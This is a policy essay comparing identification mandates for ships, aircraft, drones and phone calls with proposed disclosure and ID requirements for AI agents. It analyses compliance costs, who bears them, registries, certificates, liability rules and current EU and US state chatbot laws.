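Most aircraft in busy American airspace must have ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, position, altitude and speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010) gave owners until 1 January 2020, almost ten years, to install it. The agency expected to finish the ground network by 2013, which would give pilots about seven years of experience with it before the deadline. Airlines could install the equipment during maintenance they had already planned.

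The FAA estimated that the equipment would cost the industry between $2.5 billion and $6.2 billion. At a 7% discount rate, the rule's estimated net effect ranged from a loss of $2.02 billion to a benefit of $0.59 billion, depending on the assumptions.

The costs and benefits also fell on different people. Airlines stood to gain from shorter delays and lower fuel use, while private pilots, who cause few delays, gained little. In the rule's section on general aviation, which covers most private flying and was republished by AVweb, the estimated cost to owners is $1.2 billion to $4.5 billion and the estimated benefit is up to $200 million, so they would pay at least six times what they gained. The cost estimate came from the original proposal, before the FAA made the equipment cheaper by dropping a requirement for a second antenna.

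The FAA considered exempting about 150,000 small piston aircraft, according to its analysis of alternatives. It decided against this because the system works best when every aircraft in the same airspace can be seen. From 2016 it offered up to 20,000 rebates of $500 to owners of single-engine piston aircraft. Owners could claim the rebate only after installing the equipment and proving in flight that it worked. The rebates could cost the government at most $10 million, or 0.4% of the FAA's lowest estimate of industry costs. A basic unit cost about $2,000 before installation, so owners still paid most of the expense.

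The stronger incentive was access to airspace. An aircraft without ADS-B Out can still fly in much of the country, but generally not at high altitudes or near the busiest airports. Pilots who also bought a compatible receiver could get free weather reports and see nearby traffic. To protect privacy, the FAA lets pilots with certain equipment broadcast a temporary random code instead of an identifiable one, but only when they fly by sight, without a flight plan or help from air traffic control.

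False signals are easier to catch in the air than at sea because controllers combine ADS-B with radar. A false aircraft would appear in the ADS-B data but not on radar. The FAA planned to keep all 150 of its long-range secondary radars and about half of those around busy airports as a backup, so the public continues to pay for an independent check. Some commenters accused the FAA of shifting its costs onto aircraft owners. The agency replied that the new ground stations would cost more than it saved on radar.

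Exemptions and gaps in identification rules can still be deadly. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the helicopter was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. On 7 December 2026 congressional leaders reached a deal on a safety bill that includes a 2031 mandate for ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts (Walsh 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*).

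The longest-running dispute is about who may use the data. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up the broadcasts, and enthusiasts have published the movements of celebrities' and executives' private jets. When the FAA proposed the rule, pilots warned that it could lead to constant tracking and user fees. The FAA answered that pilots have no right to privacy in the national airspace and that the rule itself created no fee. But airports later began using the broadcasts to identify who had landed and bill them.

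Lawmakers then proposed the Pilot and Aircraft Privacy Act, a 2025 bill that would ban using ADS-B to charge landing fees or start enforcement cases unrelated to safety. Montana had already passed its own restriction (AIN, *New Pilot Privacy Bill Would Curb ADS-B Misuse*, 2025), and Louisiana followed in June 2026 (Ryan, *Louisiana Governor Signs Ban on ADS-B Billing*, 2026). In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 396 to 10 for a wider safety bill that included a version of the federal ban, despite strong opposition from airports (AAAE, *House Passes ALERT Act with PAPA Provisions*, 2026). Negotiators were still discussing the ban in late October (AIN, *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire*, 2026).

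Both sides have a reasonable case. AOPA argues that airports can charge whatever fees they like but should identify aircraft some other way, because the government made pilots buy these transmitters for safety. The office of Rep. Bob Onder, the House sponsor, adds that fees may push owners to fly with the transmitters off. State tax agencies reply that the ban would shelter private jet owners from taxes they owe, according to Bloomberg Tax's *States Slam Air Privacy Act as Tax Dodge for Personal Jet Owners* (2026).

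Even a fair landing fee can discourage disclosure if the airport bills only the aircraft that broadcast. The same would happen if websites used agent IDs to charge higher prices. Billing silent aircraft too would remove the incentive to hide, but the airport would need another way to identify them.

### Drones

The FAA's Remote ID rule, issued in January 2021, requires most drones to broadcast their position, altitude and speed, the pilot's location, and an identifier, which is either a serial number or a temporary code. Recreational drones under 250 grams are generally exempt.

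New drones usually have the transmitter built in. The owner of an older drone can add a module, which typically costs $100 to $300, or fly only at approved sites where drones don't need one. The FAA put the net cost of the rule at about $227 million over ten years, at a 3% discount rate. An earlier proposal would also have made drones send their data over the internet, which could have meant a monthly subscription for each owner. The FAA dropped that requirement after widespread objections.

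Manufacturers and owners pay for the equipment, and owners get little in return except permission to fly. Drone pilots who broadcast receive no traffic service or weather reports. For hobbyists with cheap home-built drones, a broadcast module could cost a large part of the drone's value.

Drone pilots had until 16 September 2023 to comply with the FAA's remote identification rule. But broadcast modules were scarce, and the FAA had not yet approved many of the sites where drones could fly without them, so it delayed enforcement until 16 March 2024. Enforcing the rule earlier would have punished pilots who wanted to comply but couldn't.

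Tyler Brennan, whose business sold racing-drone equipment, challenged the rule in court as an unconstitutional search. In July 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in *Brennan v. Dickson*. It held that people who fly drones in the open generally can't expect their location during a flight to be private. The signal reaches only people nearby and lasts only as long as the flight, and the public can't use the serial number to look up the owner's name. The court was considering the rule in general, so a pilot whom the government tracked over many flights could still bring a separate case.

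Limiting the signal's range and keeping the owner's name private protect drone pilots from distant strangers, but less so from someone nearby, who can use a phone app to find out where the pilot is standing. Some pilots therefore fear harassment or theft. Ships and airliners don't have this problem, because a stranger who knows where they are can rarely walk up to the person in charge.

The main weakness was that many police forces could not yet use the signals, even though drone owners had already bought the transmitters. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that many state, local and tribal police forces knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA was building a way for police to match a drone's identifier to its owner, but it had no plan or timetable for finishing it.

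A drone that broadcasts nothing is hard to trace. Seeing it doesn't identify the pilot, and the sensors that can locate it are much more expensive than a phone app. Remote ID is most useful for separating ordinary pilots from the rest so that police can concentrate on drones that don't broadcast, which works only if ordinary pilots comply.

### Phone calls

A caller can easily make a false number appear on the recipient's phone. The TRACED Act, a 2019 US law, led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require a pair of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. Under these standards, the carrier where a call starts adds a cryptographic signature, and the carrier that delivers the call checks it.

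The signature comes with one of three grades. An A means the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed that they may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. A C means only that the carrier passed on a call from elsewhere, such as a foreign network.

Carriers pay for the software, the certificates and any new equipment. Much of this cost is the same however many calls a carrier handles, so small carriers pay more per call. The TRACED Act forbids carriers from listing the cost as a separate charge on consumers' and small businesses' bills, but they can still raise their ordinary prices.

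The FCC expected that ending illegal robocalls would save the public more than $3 billion a year in wasted time and nuisance. Signing calls hasn't produced that saving on its own. Honest callers also gain less than they might expect, because a signed call from an unfamiliar business can still be labelled as spam.

A signed call can still be fraudulent because the signature covers only the number, not what the caller says. A fraudster can rent a real number, receive an A attestation, and pretend to be from a bank. When people report the number, the fraudster can rent another. Verifying an agent's identity likewise doesn't establish its intentions.

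A carrier can also sign a call it should not have signed. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a former state party official. Lingo Telecom gave the calls an A without properly confirming that its customer could use that number, and later paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case. The signature made the false number more convincing, but it also helped investigators identify which carrier to question.

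Large carriers had to start signing calls by the end of June 2021. The FCC gave carriers with no more than 100,000 lines an extra two years because of the expense. It then found that some small carriers were responsible for a disproportionate share of illegal calls, and cut a year off the extension for small carriers without their own network facilities. Those that owned physical lines kept the full extension. A small carrier that operates over the internet can place millions of calls, so its size is a poor measure of how much harm it can do.

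Older parts of the phone network can't carry signatures, so calls that cross them can arrive unsigned. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of fraud. The same is true of web requests while few agents sign theirs.

The FCC relies heavily on other carriers to check compliance. Each carrier must file a plan against illegal robocalls in a public database, and other carriers must refuse calls directly from any that aren't listed. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database because their filings were deficient. Losing access to the network can put a phone company out of business, so the threat of removal matters even to a company that would never pay a fine. An industry group also traces suspicious calls back from carrier to carrier to find where they started.

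### Where the comparison breaks down

A transponder works well partly because of the vehicle it is attached to. The table compares the evidence that remains when a sender doesn't identify itself, and what the authorities can take from that sender.

| Sender | What can reveal it if it is silent | What others can seize or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Radar, satellite images and visits to port | The ship, its cargo and entry to ports |
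| Aircraft | Radar and visits to airports | The aircraft, the pilot's licence and access to airspace |
| Drone | People who see it, and specialised sensors | The drone, if someone can find it |
| Phone call | Records kept by the carriers that handled it | The carrier's access to the phone network |
| AI agent | Its behaviour, website logs and records kept by its providers | Accounts, access to services and any bond |

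A ship that switches off its AIS still reflects radar as it did before. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* therefore combined AIS with radar images to estimate the total number of vessels, including those that neither AIS nor radar detected. Suppose 100 ships broadcast in some area, and radar picks up 60 of them along with 30 silent ships. If radar detects silent ships equally well, there are probably about 50 silent ships in total.

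The same calculation would be unreliable for agents. A website could test its detector on agents that declare themselves, but operators who want to hide their agents can make them behave more like humans. If the detector catches 60% of declared agents but only 10% of hidden ones, 30 detections of hidden agents mean there are about 300 of them, but using the 60% rate would give an estimate of 50. Researchers could measure the lower rate by running their own disguised agents, but those might not resemble the ones that real operators use, and the web has no equivalent of satellite imagery that shows every agent.

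Agents are also hard to count. A fishing boat needs one AIS device, which lasts for years and costs little compared with the boat. A deployer can run a thousand copies of an agent for an hour and then delete them. A charge of $700 per copy would stop most honest uses, while a flat charge per deployer would cost a large fraud operation almost nothing per agent. It is also less clear what counts as one agent than what counts as one ship, since a single booking may involve several programs that start and stop within seconds.

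A ship also serves as security for its owner's conduct, because the authorities can board it, as they did the tanker *Skipper*. An owner loses very little when an agent is deleted, so a penalty has to target money, an account or a person instead. Arresting the operator may also be harder, because someone can run an agent from a country whose police won't cooperate.

Signatures would be easier to add to agents than to ships. A developer can add them to an agent through a software update, but retrofitting every AIS device would be slow because ships around the world need compatible equipment.

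### Which lessons carry over

Offering access in return for identification should work for agents if the service can restrict those that don't identify themselves. Aircraft owners bought ADS-B Out to use busy airspace. A travel site that limited unidentified visitors to one seat would give agents a similar reason to identify themselves. Remote ID shows the risk of requiring identification without such a reward, since a drone owner who expects no benefit and little enforcement has few reasons to comply.

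Phone calls are the closest precedent for agents that leave no useful trace. A call is as easy to copy as a message from an agent, but it passes through companies that have customers, records and something to lose. Agents also depend on companies, such as cloud providers, payment services and model developers. These companies could refuse to serve deployers that fail basic identity checks, much as carriers refuse calls from unlisted carriers. Such refusals wouldn't stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer, but that person still needs an internet connection and often an account with the service the agent visits.

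The phone system also shows that whoever vouches for a customer needs a reason to do it carefully. Lingo's customer benefited from the A-level attestation, and the harm fell on the voters who got the calls. An agent registry that earned a fee for every approval and lost nothing when an approval was wrong would have the same incentive to approve everyone.

Exemptions should depend on what an agent can do rather than on the size of its operator. It made sense to exempt small boats from the AIS rule because their size limits the damage they can cause. Being small didn't limit the damage phone carriers could cause, and it doesn't limit what a student with a rented server can do. A rule could exempt an agent that only reads public pages, whoever runs it, and still cover one that sends thousands of emails or holds large numbers of seats.

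The ten-year wait for ADS-B Out would be too long for AI agents, because developers can change software in weeks and AI would be very different after ten years. But the order of the FAA's steps for ADS-B is worth copying. The agency planned to finish the ground network long before aircraft had to broadcast, whereas drone owners had to comply with Remote ID before many police forces could use it. Before agents are required to carry an ID, websites should be able to check it and people should have somewhere to report a false one.

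Before requiring disclosure, lawmakers also need to set limits on how others may use the information. In 2004 the IMO condemned the publication of AIS data on the web because it could endanger ships, but publication continued, and researchers later used such data to find suspected illegal fishing. With ADS-B, Congress was still arguing in 2026 about fees that pilots had feared before the rule took effect. Once businesses and governments have built services or budgets around the data, restricting it takes away something they rely on. For an agent ID, lawmakers could decide at the outset whether a website may use it to set prices, whether tax officials may search it, and who may connect one booking to the next.

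## Who pays for disclosure

Phone carriers can recover the cost of signing calls through higher prices, and companies that run AI agents could do the same with the cost of disclosure. Customers who aren't named in the law may therefore pay part of that cost.

### Who gets the bill and who bears the cost

Suppose start-ups sell 1,000 bookings a day through AI agents for a fee of €2 each, and a registry begins charging them €0.40 per booking. For every cent the fee rises, customers make one fewer booking a day. For every cent less that start-ups keep per booking, they offer three fewer a day, because some turn to other work. Supply therefore responds to price three times as strongly as demand.

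If the fee stayed at €2, start-ups would offer 120 fewer bookings while customers still wanted 1,000, so the fee rises. It settles at €2.30. Customers then want 30 fewer bookings, and start-ups, which keep €1.90 after paying the registry, offer 30 fewer. Customers bear €0.30 of the charge, or three quarters, and start-ups bear €0.10. In general,

buyers' share = S/(S + D)

where S and D measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. The side that can more easily go elsewhere bears less.

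Charging customers instead would change nothing. They would pay the registry €0.40 and the fee would fall to €1.90, so a booking would still cost them €2.30. In both cases the registry collects €388 a day, and customers and start-ups lose about another €6 on the 30 bookings that no longer happen.

When only one start-up pays for disclosure, it bears a much larger share of the cost, because its customers can move to a rival that still charges €2. If demand for its bookings responds 19 times as strongly as its supply, the start-up bears 95% of the cost. A start-up that discloses voluntarily is in this position. It could pass on much more of the cost if all its competitors had to disclose too.

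Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), written for the British government, modelled how the cost of AI regulation reaches consumers. In the model, firms first decide how much of the cost to pass on, and consumers then adjust their spending to the higher prices. The consultancy criticised an earlier EU study for counting only the cost of compliance. It described its own results as indications rather than projections.

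### Why fixed costs favour large firms

As with phone carriers, much of the cost is the same whatever a firm's size. If managing keys, records and legal duties costs €60,000 a year, that is €0.006 per booking for a firm with ten million bookings and €30 for a firm with two thousand. The small firm can't add €30 to a €2 fee when its largest rival needs to add less than a cent, so its owners bear the cost until they give up. If enough small firms leave the market, customers may pay more because the remaining firms have less competition.

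In Frontier Economics' figures for Britain in 2020, 82% of the 1,506 AI firms were small, with an average revenue of about £1.8 million, while the 59 large firms averaged about £68 million. A fixed cost of £60,000 would be 3.4% of the average small firm's revenue and less than 0.1% of the average large firm's. Applying rules to each type of product doesn't close this gap. Frontier Economics assumed that a small firm makes two types of AI product and a large one makes ten, so the large firm would pay five times as much but have almost 39 times the revenue.

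Rules that differ from place to place add to the fixed cost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states. A lawyer takes about as long to read a new law for a small client as for a large one.

Small firms can reduce their cost per booking by sharing a signing service. If 500 of them used one that cost €60,000 a year, each would pay €120, or €0.06 per booking at 2,000 bookings a year. That is still ten times what the largest firm pays per booking, but only 3% of a €2 fee.

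The best-known official cost estimate is a poor guide to the cost of disclosure because it covers high-risk systems, which have much heavier duties. In that estimate, from 2021, the European Commission put the total cost of complying with its proposed AI Act at between €100 million and €500 million. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost more than €30 billion by 2025. The research institute CEPS (2021), which had worked on the study behind the 17%, replied that this extrapolation was wrong. Adding a line to an email that says an AI wrote it should cost far less than any of these figures suggest, but proving who is behind the agent is the expensive part of disclosure.

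### Four principles for dividing the cost

Four principles could help a lawmaker decide who should pay for disclosure. The table shows how they apply to everyone involved in a booking.

| Who should pay | Model developer | Deployer | User | Counterparty | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever creates the risk | For flaws in the model | For careless set-up | For harmful instructions | For refusals that push agents into hiding | Nothing |
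| Whoever can prevent harm most cheaply | For training models to admit that they are AIs | For signing requests and labelling emails | For giving clear instructions | For checks before large sales | For tracing fraud across borders |
| Whoever benefits | A share of its sales | A share of its subscriptions | A fee per booking | A fee per query | A contribution for greater public trust |
| The public, for shared infrastructure | Its own systems | Its own keys | Nothing beyond taxes | Its own checks | The registry, standards and testing tools |

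Charging whoever creates the risk seems fair, and it gives them a reason to create less. A reseller who holds forty seats should pay more than a holidaymaker who holds one. But the reseller is harder to find, so a charge on registered agents would fall mainly on honest ones. A site can avoid this by charging for the risky act, for example by taking a deposit from any customer for each seat after the second.

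Honest agents can also create work for others. Shahidi and colleagues report that job applications have become so easy to send that many firms receive several times more than in previous years. Each applicant is acting sensibly, but employers have to read the extra applications. A small charge per application would give applicants a reason to take that work into account.

Lawyers and economists often prefer to charge the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if it did nothing wrong. Suppose a developer could spend €1 million to train its model to admit that it is an AI. If 10,000 start-ups each spent €5,000 on their own solution instead, the total would be €50 million and the result would probably be worse. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that companies that license a chatbot may have limited control over its design, so giving them every duty would be a mistake.

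Regulators rarely know these costs, however, and each party has a reason to claim that another could do the job for less. Assigning a duty to the wrong party matters less when the parties have a contract. If the law gives a duty to the start-up and the developer could do it for less, the start-up can pay the developer to take it on. The hotel clerk has no contract with either of them and can't easily make one over a single email, so it matters more that the law assigns the duty to label the email to the right party.

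Charging those who benefit would spread the cost widely, since the customer gets a cheap fare, the start-up gets a subscription and the site gets a sale. But it can make people pay for protection against harm that others cause. The clerk benefits from knowing that an AI wrote an email, yet it would be odd to charge the clerk for the label. Charging beneficiaries works better when a counterparty wants extra information for its own purposes. For example, if the travel site wants to confirm a customer's frequent-flyer status before offering an upgrade, it can pay for the query.

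Many taxpayers never use an AI agent and could reasonably object to funding a registry for some of the world's richest companies. Public money is easier to justify for the part that everyone shares. The registry benefits people who no longer have to prove they are human, but nobody can bill each of them. Adding an agent also costs the registry very little, so a high fee would keep out agents that are cheap to include. Governments could partly meet the taxpayers' objection by raising the money from a levy on the largest operators.

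The EU plans public infrastructure that agents could use. Under a 2025 proposal, European Business Wallets would give companies one tool for proving their identity and signing documents. The European Commission estimates that universal adoption could save businesses up to €150 billion a year. This figure covers business administration in general, and identifying agents would account for only a small part of it.

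### How current law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act makes the company that sells the agent do most of the work of disclosure. Article 50(1) requires the "provider", whoever offers an AI system under its own name, to design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In the booking example, the provider is the start-up, even if another company built the model. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

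The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that an agent should disclose both that it is an AI and the person on whose behalf it acts. A provider that can't predict when its agent will meet a person should design it to identify itself wherever such a meeting is reasonably likely. A label at the top of an email is acceptable, but a hidden watermark or a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. The agent also has to disclose that it is an AI when asked.

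The hotel clerk therefore has a right to know that an AI sent the email. The travel site may not have that right, because the disclosure duty doesn't cover exchanges between machines whose output isn't meant to reach a person. Disclosing the customer's name could also conflict with registries that keep it secret, unless regulators accept a code that can be traced to the customer.

Article 50(4) puts a separate duty on the "deployer", which the Act defines as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for purely personal purposes. Deployers have to label deep fakes. They also have to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A hotel chain that let an AI write and post flood warnings without review would have to label them. A private person who shares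 a deep fake for fun would not have to label it, and neither would a platform that only carries it, though the Commission encourages platforms to keep existing labels.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, while for larger companies it is the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €30,000 per fine. If a disclosure duty cost it €60,000 a year, paying one such fine a year would cost less than complying. A label costs too little for this to matter, but the cap would be too low to enforce an expensive duty.

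U.S. states have acted while Congress has done little to regulate AI, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) sets out California's older bot law, and the law firm Wiley describes most of the newer ones in *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. The table shows the main duties in force in early December 2026.

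| State law | Who has to disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, bots | The person using the bot | When the bot would otherwise deceive someone in order to make a sale or influence a vote |
| Maine, consumer transactions | The person or business using the chatbot | When a reasonable consumer could think it is human |
| Utah, consumer transactions | The business using the AI | When a consumer clearly asks, and without a request in high-risk dealings with regulated professions |
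| New York, companion chatbots | The operator | At the start, with reminders in long conversations |
| California, companion chatbots | The operator | When a reasonable person would otherwise think it is human |
| Hawaii, companion chatbots | The provider | When a user is communicating with the chatbot |

Companion chatbots are designed for continuing, often personal, conversation. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts nine more states whose laws on them take effect in 2027, though Wiley dates Connecticut's from October 2026. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the organisation offering a chatbot to the public is responsible for it, whatever model the chatbot runs on. That organisation can face penalties of up to $15,000 a day in New York, and in California people who suffer harm can sue.

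These laws would rarely apply to the travel assistant. All 12 companion laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business or other narrow purposes. Most of the state laws also protect a consumer who talks to a company's bot, but the travel assistant works for a consumer and writes to a company. A hotel clerk in Maine may therefore have no right to a disclosure that a clerk in Lisbon would get. California's older law could apply if the agent posed as a person to deceive the clerk into a deal. A bill to extend that law stalled in committee in August 2025.

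Companies also try to influence who bears the burden of disclosure. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. An exemption from disclosure saves the company money and leaves people who use or encounter the product to find out for themselves what it is.

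### Paying for registries and certificates

Suppose a registry costs €2 million a year and serves 10,000 deployers, which together make 100 million bookings a year. A flat fee would be €200 per deployer. A student whose home-made agent makes 20 bookings a year would then pay €10 per booking, the entire gain from a booking in the first example. A fee of €0.02 per booking would raise the same amount and charge the student €0.40 a year. Collecting that could cost more than it brings in, so the registry might do better to charge small users nothing and large ones slightly more.

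Certificates could be free for everyone. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit funded by sponsors and donations, issues free security certificates to websites. Its costs are low because a computer checks whether the applicant controls the web address. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that encrypted web connections became normal without central enforcement, after browsers, search engines and other organisations promoted them. The large networks that sit in front of websites could promote signed agent requests in the same way.

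Like other signatures, a free certificate would show only that a request came from whoever controls a particular key, so it would suit fare searches better than large payments.

Companies and their customers also share the benefit of a subsidy. If the government paid start-ups €0.40 for every signed booking, customers in the first example would get €0.30 of it through lower fees. Large firms would collect most of the payments because they make most of the bookings. A grant towards fixed costs would do more for small firms, and the government could withhold it until the system worked, as the FAA did with its ADS-B rebate. The government would also have to stop large companies from setting up subsidiaries to claim extra grants.

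Websites can compensate agents for identifying themselves by giving them better access, such as higher search limits. This costs the site little, but when its servers are busy, faster service for identified agents means slower service for everyone else, including people without an agent. If the required ID costs €60,000 a year to run, better access also gives large firms another advantage over small ones. Certificates should therefore be cheap before sites reserve good service for agents that have them.

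Sites may also want to charge agents that identify themselves, as airports did with aircraft. In the booking example, if no site refused declared agents, the customer would gain €9.90 when the agent declared itself and €9.00 when it passed for a person. Sites could therefore charge a declared agent up to €0.90 per booking before hiding became the better choice. If they caught three hidden agents in ten, the limit would rise to €3.40. A site that wants to recover the cost of heavy traffic could instead charge any visitor who makes more than fifty searches a day. This would not discourage disclosure unless hidden agents could easily pose as many light users.

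### Making counterparties liable for failing to check

An ID protects people only if someone checks it, and the site that could check it may not bear the losses from fraud. Suppose one booking in 1,000 is a fraud that costs a cardholder €500. Checking IDs costs the site €0.20 per booking and stops 60% of the frauds. Each check prevents an average of €0.30 in losses, which is more than it costs. But if the cardholder bears the whole loss, the site saves €0.20 per booking by not checking.

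A law could make the site share liability for fraud when it failed to check. The average loss is €0.50 per booking, so the site will check if it would otherwise bear more than 40% of that loss.

Such a law can also cause too much checking. If the fraud costs €250, a check prevents only €0.15 of losses and isn't worth its €0.20 cost. But a site would still check if it had to bear the full €0.25 otherwise. Limiting the duty to purchases above about €333, the point at which a check prevents as much loss as it costs, would avoid this.

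Lawmakers also have to decide how much a victim can collect from the site. Under joint and several liability, the cardholder can demand the full €500 from any responsible party. This helps when the fraudster has vanished, but the site then pays for a loss that was mostly the fraudster's fault. Under comparative fault, each party pays according to its share of the blame. If a court finds the site 20% at fault, the cardholder gets €100 from it and probably nothing from the fraudster.

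Colorado chose comparative fault in May 2026, when it replaced its AI Act before the Act took effect. The original law used joint and several liability, while the new one holds developers liable only for uses that they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* adds that the new law voids contracts that protect a company from liability for its own discriminatory acts. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It deals with automated decisions about consumers rather than with agents that hide, but any law on unchecked agents would also have to choose between comparative fault and joint and several liability.

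Joint liability seems better for large payments, where the victim could lose a lot and the site can spread the cost over many sales. Its main drawback is that it gives the site a reason to refuse anyone whose identity is hard to confirm. Arbel and colleagues compare tracing agents to the know-your-customer rules in finance, which require banks to identify the people behind transactions. Strict rules of this kind would put part of the burden on honest customers with unusual documents or home-made agents, who would lose access.

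The law could reduce these refusals by listing the checks that protect a site from liability. Utah gives deployers a similar assurance. A business can avoid penalties for failing to answer a customer's question about AI if its system clearly discloses, at the start and throughout the conversation, that it is not human.

### Hobbyists and open models

Someone who runs an open model on a laptop has no legal department and no customers to pass costs on to. European law treats this person differently from the start-up, though not always clearly. Article 50 covers complete AI systems, even open-source ones, but places no duty on a developer who publishes only a model. The exemption for personal use removes a deployer's duties but not a provider's. The European Commission counts an organisation that builds a system for its own use as a provider. By the same reasoning, a person who assembles a booking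 agent from an open model might count as one too.

The four principles also give different answers. A hobbyist who books one flight creates almost no risk, while a spammer with the same laptop can create a great deal. The cheapest way to get honest hobbyists to disclose is probably through the free software that runs their agents. If 50,000 people use the same program, its developer can add a default disclosure once, and most users will leave it on, though the spammer will delete it. Public money could pay for certificates, but that wouldn't make the spammer request one.

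Sites can deal with both by accepting a free certificate for a seat or two and asking for a deposit or a bank's guarantee for forty seats. A spammer could still collect forty free certificates, so the issuer would have to limit how many one person can get, perhaps by linking each to a payment card. That would exclude some people without a card and give the issuer a little information about everyone else.

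A site may not bother to support free certificates if hobbyists bring it little business. Lawmakers could require any site that accepts company-run agents to accept certified home-made ones for small purchases. The site would pay for this and probably pass much of the cost on to its other customers. If supporting the certificates cost €20,000 a year and the site handled a million bookings a year, customers would pay at most €0.02 more per booking.
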